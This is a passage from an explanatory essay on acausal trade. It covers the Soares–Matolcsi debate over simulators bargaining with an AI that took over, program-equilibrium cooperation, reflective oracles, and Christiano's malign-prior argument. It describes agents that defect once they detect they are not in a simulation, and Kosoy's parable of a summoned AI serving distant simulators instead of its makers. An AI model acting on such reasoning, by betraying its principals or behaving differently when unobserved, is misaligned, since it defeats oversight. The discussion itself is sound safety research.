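Matolcsi accepted the distinction but thought the figure far too low, since accidents of politics or war could change the outcome. Ryan Greenblatt, another participant, argued that a single quantum event some decades ago could have decided whether Soares was born. If Soares's existence lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, then one event can change the odds by far more than 2^(−75). Soares agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough if they could happen as far back as 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. He guessed that 75 would not be enough starting from the present, but said he hadn't thought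 about it in detail.

A civilisation's rescuers need not be closely related to it. Greenblatt supposed that evolved life controls 1% of the multiverse and uses a millionth of its resources to save others, which would make a hundred-millionth of all resources available for rescues. He thought that civilisations might agree to such insurance before they knew how competent they were. Soares doubted that the competent ones would join, and said that people don't enter a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour.

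He also saw a trade-off. Branches that separated from a doomed civilisation at the last minute can identify exactly whom to save, but almost none of them survive. Civilisations that have less in common with it may survive in large numbers, but they have far more doomed populations to choose among. If survivors are scarce and their model is also poor, the effects multiply. For example, if survivors have a millionth of the weight and their model has 20 excess bits, about a trillionth of the resources they might have given reaches its target.

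### What the AI knows about its own world

Matolcsi doubted that the simulators had to model the real AI. He imagined that only two AIs exist, a real one that wants paperclips and a simulated one that wants corkscrews, in very different worlds. Each learns that one of them is in a simulation, but not which. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it gets ten in return, and if the real one does, it gets nothing. Both should give up the planet, since an even chance of getting ten is worth more than an even chance of keeping one. This way, the simulators could influence the real AI without knowing what it was like. They would only need to make sure that the simulated AI can't tell that it is in a simulation.

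Soares answered that the story assumes what it is meant to show, because it gives the two AIs equal weight. He argued that in the actual multiverse, an AI would give some probability p to being in an ordinary branch and only about p × 2^(−N) to being in a simulation, because the simulators had so many other AIs to choose from. With 20 excess bits, the odds against a simulation are about a million to one.

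Matolcsi replied that the AI is as ignorant as the simulators. It doesn't know whether worlds like its own are among those that physics produces, so the same penalty applies whether it is real or simulated, and cancels out. Suppose that civilisations keep control in half of all branches, and that each of these civilisations runs two simulations. Out of 16 civilisations, eight lose control, which results in eight real AIs, and the other eight run 16 simulations in total. An AI that knew only this should give a probability of 16/24, or 2/3, to being in a simulation. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet and the number of eyes its makers have. These details may be very rare in reality, but the AI has no way of knowing that, so they are equally surprising on either hypothesis and the probability stays at 2/3.

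The two arguments diverge if we add one detail to this example. Suppose that eight designs of AI look equally plausible, but physics only ever produces design A. The simulators don't know this, so their model has three excess bits, and they run two simulations of each design. An AI of design A that doesn't know this either should still assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation. But if it knows that physics produces only its own design, it should compare the eight real AIs of design A with the two simulated ones, which lowers the probability to 1/5. An AI of design B with the same knowledge would be certain that it was in a simulation.

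The dispute therefore depends on whether an AI can tell, better than the simulators can, which worlds physics produces. If it can't, the excess entropy makes no difference to what it should believe. If it can, the odds a real AI assigns to being in a simulation fall from 2 to 1 to 2 × 2^(−N) to 1. Five excess bits would lower the probability to 1/17, and the AI would no longer have a reason to spare anyone in exchange for ten planets.

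A commenter called dxu defended Soares by considering an ideal reasoner that uses the universal prior. Dxu argued that a program that generates the multiverse and picks out a real AI is shorter than one that must also find a spacefaring civilisation and then a particular simulation. Matolcsi saw no difference, because it should take about as many bits to point to a planet with an AI on it as to a planet with a server on it. Soares replied that this would be true if the simulators ran only one simulation, but that picking one out of 2^N takes N more bits. He admitted that one step was shaky, because a real AI doesn't have the computing power to check that its past unfolded from a simple beginning.

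### How the dispute ended

Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what outside judges would decide, and Soares accepted. Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms, so the bet never went ahead. He wrote in the thread that Matolcsi had convinced him of two points, and Matolcsi confirmed that this had ended the matter.

One point was that the simulators' uncertainty about other branches need not make their simulations any less real, because the simulations run in branches with substantial weight whatever the simulators believe. The simulators could even avoid inventing AIs by waiting until a nearby alien civilisation was about to launch one and using that AI as their sample. The other point was that AIs should accept the deal even if the simulators' model is poor, as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs can't predict any difference between what real and simulated AIs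 want. AIs that follow this policy control more of the multiverse in total.

Later, dxu questioned the concession. He or she argued that if most of the histories that the simulators consider plausible occur nowhere, an ideal reasoner would expect most simulations to look different from reality, and could rule out being in one when its own world looked real. But dxu acknowledged that it was unclear how this applied to reasoners with limited computing power. Soares agreed that it would be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence, and that this would greatly reduce what simulators could gain. He considered the point moot, because simulators could still make deals with AIs in their own region.

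Soares was right to withdraw the objection to this scheme. But the scheme succeeds because the simulators don't have to find the agent they are trying to influence, so it doesn't support the claim that they could find it. The scheme also depends on the AI being young. Alexander's superintelligences can work out exactly what other universes contain, so they would know whether their own world was one that physics produces. The nearby aliens don't help answer the larger question either, because they aren't distant agents. Soares pointed out that the simulators could drop the disguise and buy the makers from the AI that had defeated them, which would be ordinary trade.

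The dilution also remains for anyone who wants to benefit one particular distant agent. Matolcsi's simulators give planets directly to the AI, which can use them as it likes. A trader that can't give the distant agent resources directly has to make what that agent values, and will make the wrong thing if it is mistaken about the agent's goals.

### Sampling a population

A predictor that only wants to know how distant agents usually behave can take a sample. If it simulates 10,000 civilisations chosen at random, the share that keep bargains will normally be within about one percentage point of the share in the whole population, whether that population contains a million civilisations or 10^100.

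Sampling partly answers the objection that possible goals multiply faster than any agent's ability to reason about them. Each extra bit in the description of a goal doubles the number of possible goals, so even at one operation per goal, Lloyd's 10^120 operations would only be enough for descriptions of just under 400 bits. No predictor can check every goal, but it can use a sample to estimate how many agents keep bargains.

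The predictor may still not learn what to offer other agents. A goal that one civilisation in a billion holds will almost certainly be missing from a sample of 10,000. If most goals are that rare, the predictor knows that most agents would honour a deal but not what most of them want. Matolcsi's quantum wheel avoids this problem by having each civilisation reward only the agents it draws and rely on other civilisations to draw the rest.

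Enlarging a sample doesn't correct its bias. If the predictor draws civilisations from a model with 20 excess bits, only about one in a million of them exists, and simulating more won't reveal the error. The estimate may still be right if the invented civilisations behave like the real ones, just as an invented gas can have the right pressure, but the predictor can't check whether they do.

A sample can be biased in other ways. In *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* (2026), Tom Davidson suggests that traders could buy information from neighbours who simulate civilisations for entertainment or research. Such simulations would show who gains power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. One participant pointed out that people who simulate for entertainment might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting result. Traders would then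 learn more about exciting histories than about typical ones, and would presumably pay less for the information.

### Free-riders

Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's note argued that sampling could undermine trade. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each will simulate a few and use the statistics to decide how to treat the rest. A civilisation can then benefit from what others provide for agents of its type without providing anything itself, since most of them never simulated it individually. If enough civilisations reason this way, trade collapses.

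The reply was that a multiverse with more civilisations also has more simulators. If each civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. Everyone could adopt the rule of rewarding a simulated civilisation only if they see it rewarding the ones it simulates. A free-rider would lose a million rewards, which should deter it. The participant who proposed this rule left open whether civilisations could arrive at it.

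The average of a million assumes that the simulators pick civilisations that exist. With 20 excess bits and a million simulations per civilisation, each real one would be simulated only about once on average, and more than a third would not be simulated at all. With 30 excess bits, fewer than one in a thousand would be. The entropy objection that Soares made to Matolcsi's scheme and later withdrew therefore applies here, because a civilisation that free-rides loses its reward only if somebody has simulated it, or one similar enough to reveal what it would do. Enforcing the rule also takes a lot of computation, since a simulator has to follow each civilisation long enough to see how it treats the civilisations in its own simulations.

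Superrational agents would need less policing. Like Oesterheld's Dennis, a superrational agent that made an exception for itself should expect similar agents to do the same, and a modest sample would be enough to expose the whole type. A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, an essay about norms shared by civilisations that never meet, similarly suggests that agents who try to exploit such norms drop out of the set of cooperators. This works only if exploiters reason differently in a way others can predict. An agent that reasons like the cooperators until the last step, then makes an exception for itself, is much harder to exclude statistically.

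*Acausal normalcy* also proposes that agents stop fixating on a particular trading partner and ask what is normal among civilisations in general. A common norm becomes a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it, so agents may come to agree that it is desirable. An agent following this advice doesn't have to identify anyone, but it needs to know what is common, which still depends on how it weights possible universes.

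## What happens when two predictors predict each other

Trade requires each side to predict what the other will do and to base its own choice on that prediction. Wolpert proved that two universes can each contain a computer that simulates the other, but his theorem sets no limit on how long a computer may take, and traders have to reach a decision. An agent that knows what it is predicted to do might do something else, or two agents might each wait for the other's answer and never choose.

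### A device that does the opposite

A box has a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Ismael (2019) uses this box in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* to raise a puzzle about determinism. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle could calculate the entire future. The box is an ordinary machine that a beginner could program, so in a deterministic universe Laplace's intelligence should be able to calculate which light will flash. But any prediction it types in beforehand will be wrong.

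Write P for the typed prediction and A for the light that flashes, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The wiring makes A = 1 − P, while a correct prediction requires P = A. Together these give

P = 1 − P,

which is true of neither 0 nor 1. More knowledge or a faster computer wouldn't help the intelligence, because the box always acts after it has the prediction.

The problem can arise even if nobody announces the prediction. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a person who wants to falsify any prediction about his choice. He knows what information the predictor has, and he has time to work out everything it implies before he chooses. If it implied that he would take a certain option, he would take another. So the information must either contain a mistake or imply nothing about which option he will take. Scriven considers this result stronger than the familiar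 point that some predictions come true only if the predictor keeps them secret, because here the predictor has no correct prediction to keep secret.

The person could also choose at random among his n options, but a predictor would still be right one time in n. He can remove even that chance by working out the prediction and choosing something else. Scriven notes that he can be sure of defeating at most n − 1 predictors this way, since n predictors might between them name every option.

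In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) explains. Scriven assumes that the predictor and the avoider both have time to finish. But the predictor has to follow the avoider's calculation, and the avoider has to follow the predictor's. Suppose that each needs a million more steps than the other uses. If the predictor takes p steps and the avoider takes a steps, then

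p ≥ a + 1,000,000 and a ≥ p + 1,000,000.

Either predictor can finish simulating an opponent that takes a fixed number of steps, but they can't each take more steps than the other. The objection applies to distant agents, who can't receive predictions from each other and would have to work them out, but not to the box, which is given the prediction. If each agent waits to finish simulating the other's decision before making its own, neither will ever decide.

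### Predicting from outside the universe

According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that the paradox arises only if the predictor is in the same universe as the system it predicts, and the system learns of the prediction and acts against it. They contrast this embedded predictor with an external one that observes the universe without being in it. If the embedded predictor types "red", the external predictor can foresee both the typing and the green flash. Nobody types the external predictor's own answer into the box, so its answer can be correct.

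Ismael has a different explanation of why embedded predictors fail. Only the whole past determines the future. However many facts an embedded predictor gathers, the laws of nature allow for something it has missed that would change the outcome. Relativity makes this worse, because some events that can affect the box before it flashes are too far away for their light to have reached the predictor when it predicts. So nobody inside a universe can collect enough information to deduce what the box will do.

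A predictor in another universe has neither problem. It can simulate the box's universe from a program that specifies everything there, then see which light flashes. The simulation leaves nothing out, and the prediction can't affect the box because neither universe can affect the other. The paradox doesn't arise as long as the prediction goes only one way.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers denies that being outside a universe is always enough to predict the choices made in it. As Takács reports, he points out that an external predictor must still use some method to work out its answer from the universe's laws and initial state. If an agent inside that universe can apply the same method to its own code, it can learn the answer without receiving any signal and then do the opposite. For an agent that does this, the method must give either a wrong answer or none. Gijsbers considers this the same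 argument as Turing's proof about the halting problem, with an agent's choice in place of a program's halting.

The paradox returns if the distant agent can model the predictor, and the outcome then depends on computing power. Suppose the predictor stops after N steps and guesses "cooperate" if it has no answer by then. A contrary agent that can run many more than N steps can follow the predictor's method to the end, see the guess and defect. A contrary agent that can run far fewer has to give up and choose in some other way, and the predictor can simulate it until it chooses. A predictor can therefore be right about contrary agents that are sufficiently weaker than itself, but it has no guarantee about stronger ones.

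Rummens replied that Gijsbers's example is an artificial construction with little relevance to human beings. That seems fair, since people can't execute each other's reasoning step by step. But Alexander's superintelligences supposedly can. Takács sides with Gijsbers and concludes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. That goes too far, because Turing's proof shows that every method fails for some systems, but a method can still succeed with others, such as clocks.

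Most traders would not want to be contrary anyway, because they gain when their partners predict them correctly. Suppose we rewire the box to flash whichever light someone predicts. A correct prediction must then satisfy P = P, which is true of both 0 and 1. Similarly, if two agents each intend to do whatever the other does, it is consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. Willing traders therefore need a way to settle on one of several consistent predictions in a finite time.

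### Copying an opponent without an endless regress

Computer scientists and game theorists study this problem with program games, in which each player is a program that can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This avoids any regress, but renaming a single variable in one program would end the cooperation.

A more flexible program could simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent does. But against a copy of itself, it would simulate a program that simulates a program, and so on forever. A time limit doesn't easily solve this. If both programs stop after a billion steps, the outer one always reaches its limit first, because the steps it simulates count towards that limit. It then needs a default move. If the default is to cooperate, an opponent can exploit it by running for a billion steps before defecting.

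*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a better solution, a program with two rules that Oesterheld published in 2019.

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate what the opponent does against this program, and do the same.

If ε = 0.05, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain of simulations when the program plays a copy of itself. The chain ends with probability one, after an average of 1/0.05 = 20 runs, including the first. It exceeds 100 runs only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that was simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so the two players are certain to cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program cooperates only the 5% of the time that the first rule applies.

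The program also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim), a constant defector gets an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. An opponent that cooperates with probability c gets

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c,

which rises with c whenever ε is below 2/3. The best it can do is always cooperate and get 3. A smaller ε leaves less to gain from defecting but requires more computing. With ε = 0.001, for example, the average chain has 1,000 runs.

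These figures assume that the opponent can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it could, it would cooperate in simulations, defect in the real game and get 4 every time. They also assume that the programs are compatible. Suppose the second player's program is the same except that its first rule is to defect immediately with probability 0.05. Whichever program stops the chain determines the result, so the first player cooperates about 51% of the time and the second about 49%. Since each player runs its own chain with its own random numbers, their choices differ about half the time.

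In a program game, each player receives the other's code. Distant agents would have to derive it, which requires knowing which universes matter, having enough computing power and finding the right agent. They would also need enough memory for the simulations, and a superintelligence that uses most of its memory to reach a decision can't hold a chain of 20 nested simulations of minds its own size. It could instead commit to obeying a small program, so that its partner would have to simulate only that program. But if it chose the program by predicting its partner's choice, the regress would start again. To avoid this, each agent would have to choose its program on general grounds before modelling the other, and the two choices would have to turn out compatible.

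### Cooperation by proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, instead of simulating the opponent. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

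□X means "X has a proof" in a standard system of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if □X, then X", it can also prove X. The system can therefore prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because it seems the system should accept that claim for every statement.

Let A mean that the first program cooperates and B that the second does. Their code makes two things true:

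A if and only if □B, and B if and only if □A.

Now let X be the statement "A and B". The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Then A has a proof and so does B.
2. Since B has a proof, the first program finds it and cooperates, so A is true. Since A has a proof, the second program cooperates for the same reason, so B is true.
3. This shows that if □X, then X. The reasoning is elementary enough to carry out within the system.
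4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove X. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The programs don't need identical code, because the argument uses only the two conditions linking A and B. The argument works even if the programs search for proofs in different systems, as long as both systems recognisably include ordinary arithmetic, which minds in very different universes might share. A defector can't exploit such a program, because the program cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and a sound system can't prove a false statement.

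However, small differences in design can reverse the outcome. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2022 that two programs will both defect if each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect, even though this design sounds friendlier. The same four steps show this if we let A and B mean that the programs defect.

The original program is also impractical because its search has no limit, so if no proof exists, it searches forever and never defects. Critch fixed this in a 2019 paper by limiting the search to proofs up to a certain length and proving a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for the limit. Two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. The proof they find can be much shorter than the search for it, because it establishes what the searches would find without reproducing every step.

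This method is the most promising for partners of unequal power, because a weak agent may be able to prove something about a strong agent that it could never simulate. But each agent still has to know the code that determines the other's choice, and that code has to be simple enough to allow a proof of manageable length. Agents that wanted partners could design their decision code to be this simple. If a mind's decisions emerge from billions of interacting parts, there may be no manageable proof that it will cooperate, even if it would.

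### Simulating both players together

Kovarik and colleagues study a third method, in which a hypothetical device has both players' code and shows them what simulated versions of themselves would do before they play. A single simulation isn't enough to make them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have watched it know that they are in the real game, where a defection has no further consequences, so they defect whatever it showed.

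The simulated players therefore get the device too, as do the players they simulate, and so on. At each level, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation, which keeps the chain finite. The players at the deepest level act first. The players one level up see what they did and then act. This continues up to the real players, whose choices alone determine the payoffs. With a 1% chance of stopping, there are 100 levels on average, including the real one.

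A player about to choose knows how many simulations lie below it but not how many levels lie above. Call the probability of running another simulation p, which here is 0.99. The player should then give probability p to being in a simulation. Suppose that everyone follows the rule "cooperate if everyone cooperated at every level below, and otherwise defect". If a player defects and is real, it gets 4 instead of 3. If it is in a simulation, everyone above sees the defection and defects, so the real player gets 1 instead of 3. On average, defecting changes its payoff by

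(1 − p) × 1 − p × 2 = 0.01 − 1.98 = −1.97.

With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever p is above 1/3. This reasoning doesn't depend on any particular answer to Newcomb's problem, because a simulated player's choice affects what the players above it see.

The game can be proved strategically equivalent to an ordinary repeated game in which future rounds count for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last, and nobody knows which round is the last. Results about repeated games therefore apply, including the folk theorem. Under this theorem, almost any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if p is high enough and every player does better than the worst the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes mutual cooperation, but also arrangements in which one player can defect without being punished whenever the number of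 simulations below is divisible by ten. The method makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on the same arrangement.

Agents in separate universes can't share a device. Each could build its own, but the two devices would end the simulations at different points, so the real players would see histories of different lengths. The theorem doesn't cover this case, although two agents who both followed the cooperative rule would still cooperate, because they would see only cooperation. Replacing the random stopping points with a formula known to both agents wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that could calculate where the simulations end would know when it was in the real game and could then defect without fear of punishment.

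As with Oesterheld's program, the simulated players must be unable to tell that they are simulated, but a capable agent might find an experiment that reveals it. Another assumption is that simulated agents care about what happens in reality and not about their own simulated world. If a simulated agent wanted paperclips wherever it happened to be, it would have less reason to cooperate in order to influence the level above.

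### Learning about an opponent

An agent without its opponent's code could start with a range of hypotheses about how the opponent plays and revise their probabilities as the game goes on. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that this can work in a repeated game if the players' initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the way the other actually plays. Both players' forecasts then become accurate, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

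*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might follow. Ann uses her list to work out her own best strategy, which may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his best strategy may change too. His new strategy may not be on Ann's list, and if she adds it, her best strategy may change again. To avoid this, each list must already include the strategy that the other person would find best given their own list.

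Even a list of every computable strategy is too small. An agent that weighs all these strategies with the universal prior is doing something no computer can do exactly, so its own strategy isn't on the list. Two ideal reasoners of this kind would each give zero probability to an opponent like themselves. This matters for Alexander's pact because its members most need to predict other ideal reasoners.

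In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved this problem with a "reflective oracle". In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case it may answer at random.

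The oracle can handle contrary machines because its answers can be random. Take a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r is above 1/2, the oracle must always say yes. Then r = 1 and the machine never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
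- If 1 − r is below 1/2, the oracle must always say no. Then r = 0 and the machine always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and r = 1/2 is consistent.

A predictor with a reflective oracle would therefore have a correct forecast even for a machine like the box with two lights, but the forecast would only be that each light has a 50% chance of turning on. Because this forecast favors neither light, the machine can't do the opposite of what it predicts, but the predictor also has very little to act on.

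The class of machines that can consult a reflective oracle includes ideal reasoners about that same class, so these reasoners can have a grain of truth about each other. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can print a series of guesses for each of the oracle's answers that eventually settles on the right one. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because a program can start with the guess "never stops" and change it if the program being tested stops. But in both cases, nobody can tell in general when the guesses have settled.

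Wyeth extended these results in 2025 with Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, constructing a limit-computable class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. In repeated games with known rules, reasoners from this class learn to predict each other. If they don't know the rules, ordinary Bayesian learning can fail, because a reasoner may never test a false belief. They can still approach an equilibrium if they regularly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true.

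A superintelligence could approximate a limit-computable oracle, but it would not know how good its approximation was. Reflective oracles also aren't unique, and better approximation doesn't solve that problem. Suppose that two machines each query an oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to output 1, and each outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle can consistently answer yes to both queries or no to both. If 1 stands for cooperation and 0 for defection, the first oracle predicts that both machines will cooperate and the second that both will defect. Two agents in separate universes who relied on different oracles could reason perfectly and still mispredict each other.

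### Predictors that include themselves

Meulemans and colleagues apply these ideas to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Each hypothesis such an agent considers is a program for a complete universe, which generates the agent's own actions as well as its observations. Since the agent is uncertain which universe it is in, it is also uncertain what it will do. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates, and in many of those, similar agents cooperate too. It can then expect its twin to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, much as in superrational reasoning.

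The authors give these agents a grain of truth by defining a universal predictor that averages over all such universes, including those whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists and that its forecasts become accurate in any universe it averages over. They also prove that, under further conditions, groups of these agents end up in a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing it is likely to observe contradicts those beliefs.

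This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. The paper shows that for any environment and any fixed, non-random behaviour, some set of beliefs makes that behaviour an equilibrium. For example, an agent that believed any change in its habits would bring disaster would never change them, so it would never discover its mistake.

Another of their theorems seems more useful for distant agents, because it applies before any observation. If an agent gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, it can't treat its own behaviour as independent of its environment. A program that describes two similar agents can reuse most of the description of one for the other, so it is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated agents, and its universe gets more weight. The theorem doesn't show how strong the dependence is for a particular partner, or whether cooperating makes that partner more likely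 to cooperate, let alone by the margin of 1/3 needed with the earlier payoffs.

The results about learning are less help, because they describe what happens as observations accumulate, and a distant agent never supplies any.

The paper acknowledges that its ideal agents are uncomputable and that practical approximations will probably lose the grain of truth. It leaves open how much of the benefit would survive. The agents must also all consult the same oracle and, with the new predictor, share the same prior. The paper describes this as a kind of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers already fit together before the agents start to reason. It expresses hope that future work will find ways for agents to reach roughly consistent predictions without it. Agents in separate universes would need such a method, unless they had all somehow settled on the same oracle independently.

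## Whether distant agents could shape a predictor's beliefs by simulating it

A predictor that weights universes by the length of their programs may give weight to universes whose inhabitants are trying to predict it. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could control the predictor's most important forecasts, which would make this weighting, known as the universal prior, "malign". This is the best-developed argument in which agents in one universe predict a decision-maker in another, and Christiano treats their ability to do so as a threat rather than a basis for trade.

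### How the argument works

Christiano imagines an AI that feeds the bits its camera has recorded into the universal prior and bases economically important decisions on the resulting forecasts. A straightforward program that outputs these bits might compute our physics from the beginning and read off what reaches the camera. Christiano thinks a different kind of program could have more weight.

1. A short program generates a universe with simple laws and runs it for a very long time.
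2. Intelligent life arises there and spreads until it controls most of that universe.
3. The inhabitants notice that their physics is simple, so programs that contain them have a lot of weight in the prior. They search other universes for places where somebody is using the prior to make an important decision.
4. They simulate those places and learn which bits the decision-maker has observed so far.
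5. They write out the same bits, followed by a continuation of their own choosing, in a part of their universe that a short program would be likely to read.
6. Some programs that generate their universe now match everything the decision-maker has seen, and forecast the altered continuation.

If programs whose forecasts the simulators have altered outweigh the unaltered ones, the decision-maker believes the altered forecast. The simulators could, for example, forecast that disaster will follow unless the decision-maker builds a machine that shares the simulators' values.

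The shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might run a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains how such a detour could make a program shorter, using an invented version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Python has a command that runs any quoted text as a program, and the quoted text doesn't need the repetition. So the shortest way to write almost any long program is to spell out that one command and put ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

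Xu estimates that describing the extra universe would add very little to a program's length. Programmers have written the Game of Life in as few as six bytes. He allows eight more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for a rule that reads one cell at intervals, for a total of 16 bytes. His wider range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. He guesses that the observations of somebody making an important decision with the prior contain at least a million bytes of information, which every competing program has to account for. Nobody knows whether an eight-byte pattern can lead to intelligent life, but even 1,000 bytes would be only a thousandth of that million.

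Xu argues that a program whose forecasts are honest until the crucial decision and deceptive afterwards doesn't incur the same penalty as a universe whose laws make an exception at the last moment. The program contains only laws, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, and the deception results from what the inhabitants decide to do.

### Comparing the two descriptions

Dai made the comparison more precise in a reply to Wyeth, who quotes it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth calls the decision-maker's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Dai assumes that both are deterministic and have the same laws of physics, P, but may start differently. If K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y, the two descriptions have these lengths:

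real planet: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(pointer to the planet | the rest)

one simulation: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation | the rest)

The laws add the same length to both descriptions. Dai imagines each simulation as a full physical reconstruction of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at a crucial moment. The reconstruction and the nanobots add nothing to the second description, because they develop from Adversaria's starting conditions without further instructions. If the starting conditions and the pointers also add about the same length to both descriptions, one simulation has about as much weight as the real planet.

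Suppose Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with this weight. Since log₂(10^12) is about 40, this has the same effect as making the description of a single simulation 40 bits shorter. Even if Adversaria's starting conditions took 30 bits more to describe than Predictoria's, the simulations together would outweigh the real planet by about 930 to 1. If they took 50 bits more, the planet would outweigh the simulations by about 1,100 to 1.

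The 40 bits depend on how easy the simulations are to describe. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant denied that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. A civilisation can put one simulation somewhere very easy to describe, such as the exact centre of its universe, but it can't put a trillion there. If describing the location of each of the trillion takes 40 more bits than describing that of a lone simulation, each has about a trillionth of the weight and the total barely changes. The simulators' influence therefore depends less on how many simulations they run than on how many easily described places they control.

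Dai adds that universes like Adversaria, as a group, must not have much less weight than universes like Predictoria. This requires it to be fairly common for advanced civilisations to run such simulations. If only one in a million did, the penalty would be 20 bits, half of what the trillion simulations add.

### The surprise of being a decision-maker

Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument because a program that goes through Adversaria still has to specify the right planet in Predictoria. He later partly changed his mind. An honest program has to pick out the AI's camera from every place whose data it could report, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. A program that reads the simulators' messages has far fewer candidates to choose from, because the simulators imitate only decision-makers.

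Xu roughly estimates this advantage. The simulators care most about universes where people use a version of the prior that makes Adversaria look simple, and he guesses that these are between one in a million and one in a billion of all universes. Ignoring the rest saves the simulators 20 to 30 bits. If they also care about only one decision in 1,000, they save another 10 bits.

Wyeth thinks the advantage comes from a flaw in the prior. The prior does not assume that its user is part of the universe and runs on a computer, so a user who relies on it should be surprised to find itself inside a robot rather than a dust cloud. He compares this to an argument for God: you would be unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock unless another thinking being had wanted you to exist, so you should work out what He wants and do it. Wyeth thinks the prior gives such reasoning more weight than people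 would.

Vanessa Kosoy thinks the problem is more general. In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy imagines seven wizards who summon a being of godlike intelligence, the Holy One, to save their world. The Holy One soon masters the local physics, but wonders why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid. It develops "metacosmology", a theory of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. It learns that many civilisations would simulate a world like the wizards' from the Holy One's point of view. It concludes that these civilisations are its real summoners, and serves them instead of the wizards.

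The Holy One can't predict any foreign universe in detail and only estimates statistics, which is the weak version of the claim about distant agents. Kosoy argues that any agent could be vulnerable if it favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations and is clever enough to do metacosmology. One reader objected that no cosmological argument would persuade a person to stab their own family, because people respond much more strongly to what is in front of them. The reply was that people have done very counterintuitive things because they believed a god would send them to heaven or hell.

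### What the simulators would have to do

The simulators have a harder task than the Holy One. To explain the camera's data as well as an honest program does, they must match it bit for bit, which requires exact knowledge of one agent's history. If their physics were like ours, this would take far too much energy. Judging by Vazza's figures, even a coarse simulation of one Earth could use up the energy of the observable universe within thousands of years. Xu answers that the resources needed are roughly fixed, while the possible gains extend over many universes, and that some universes have far more computing power than others.

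One participant in the debate thought that simulating history exactly was the hardest part for the simulators, and that this difficulty might leave the prior itself harmless. An agent that only reasons about the prior could still be in danger, because it can't check a simulation's historical accuracy any better than the simulators can.

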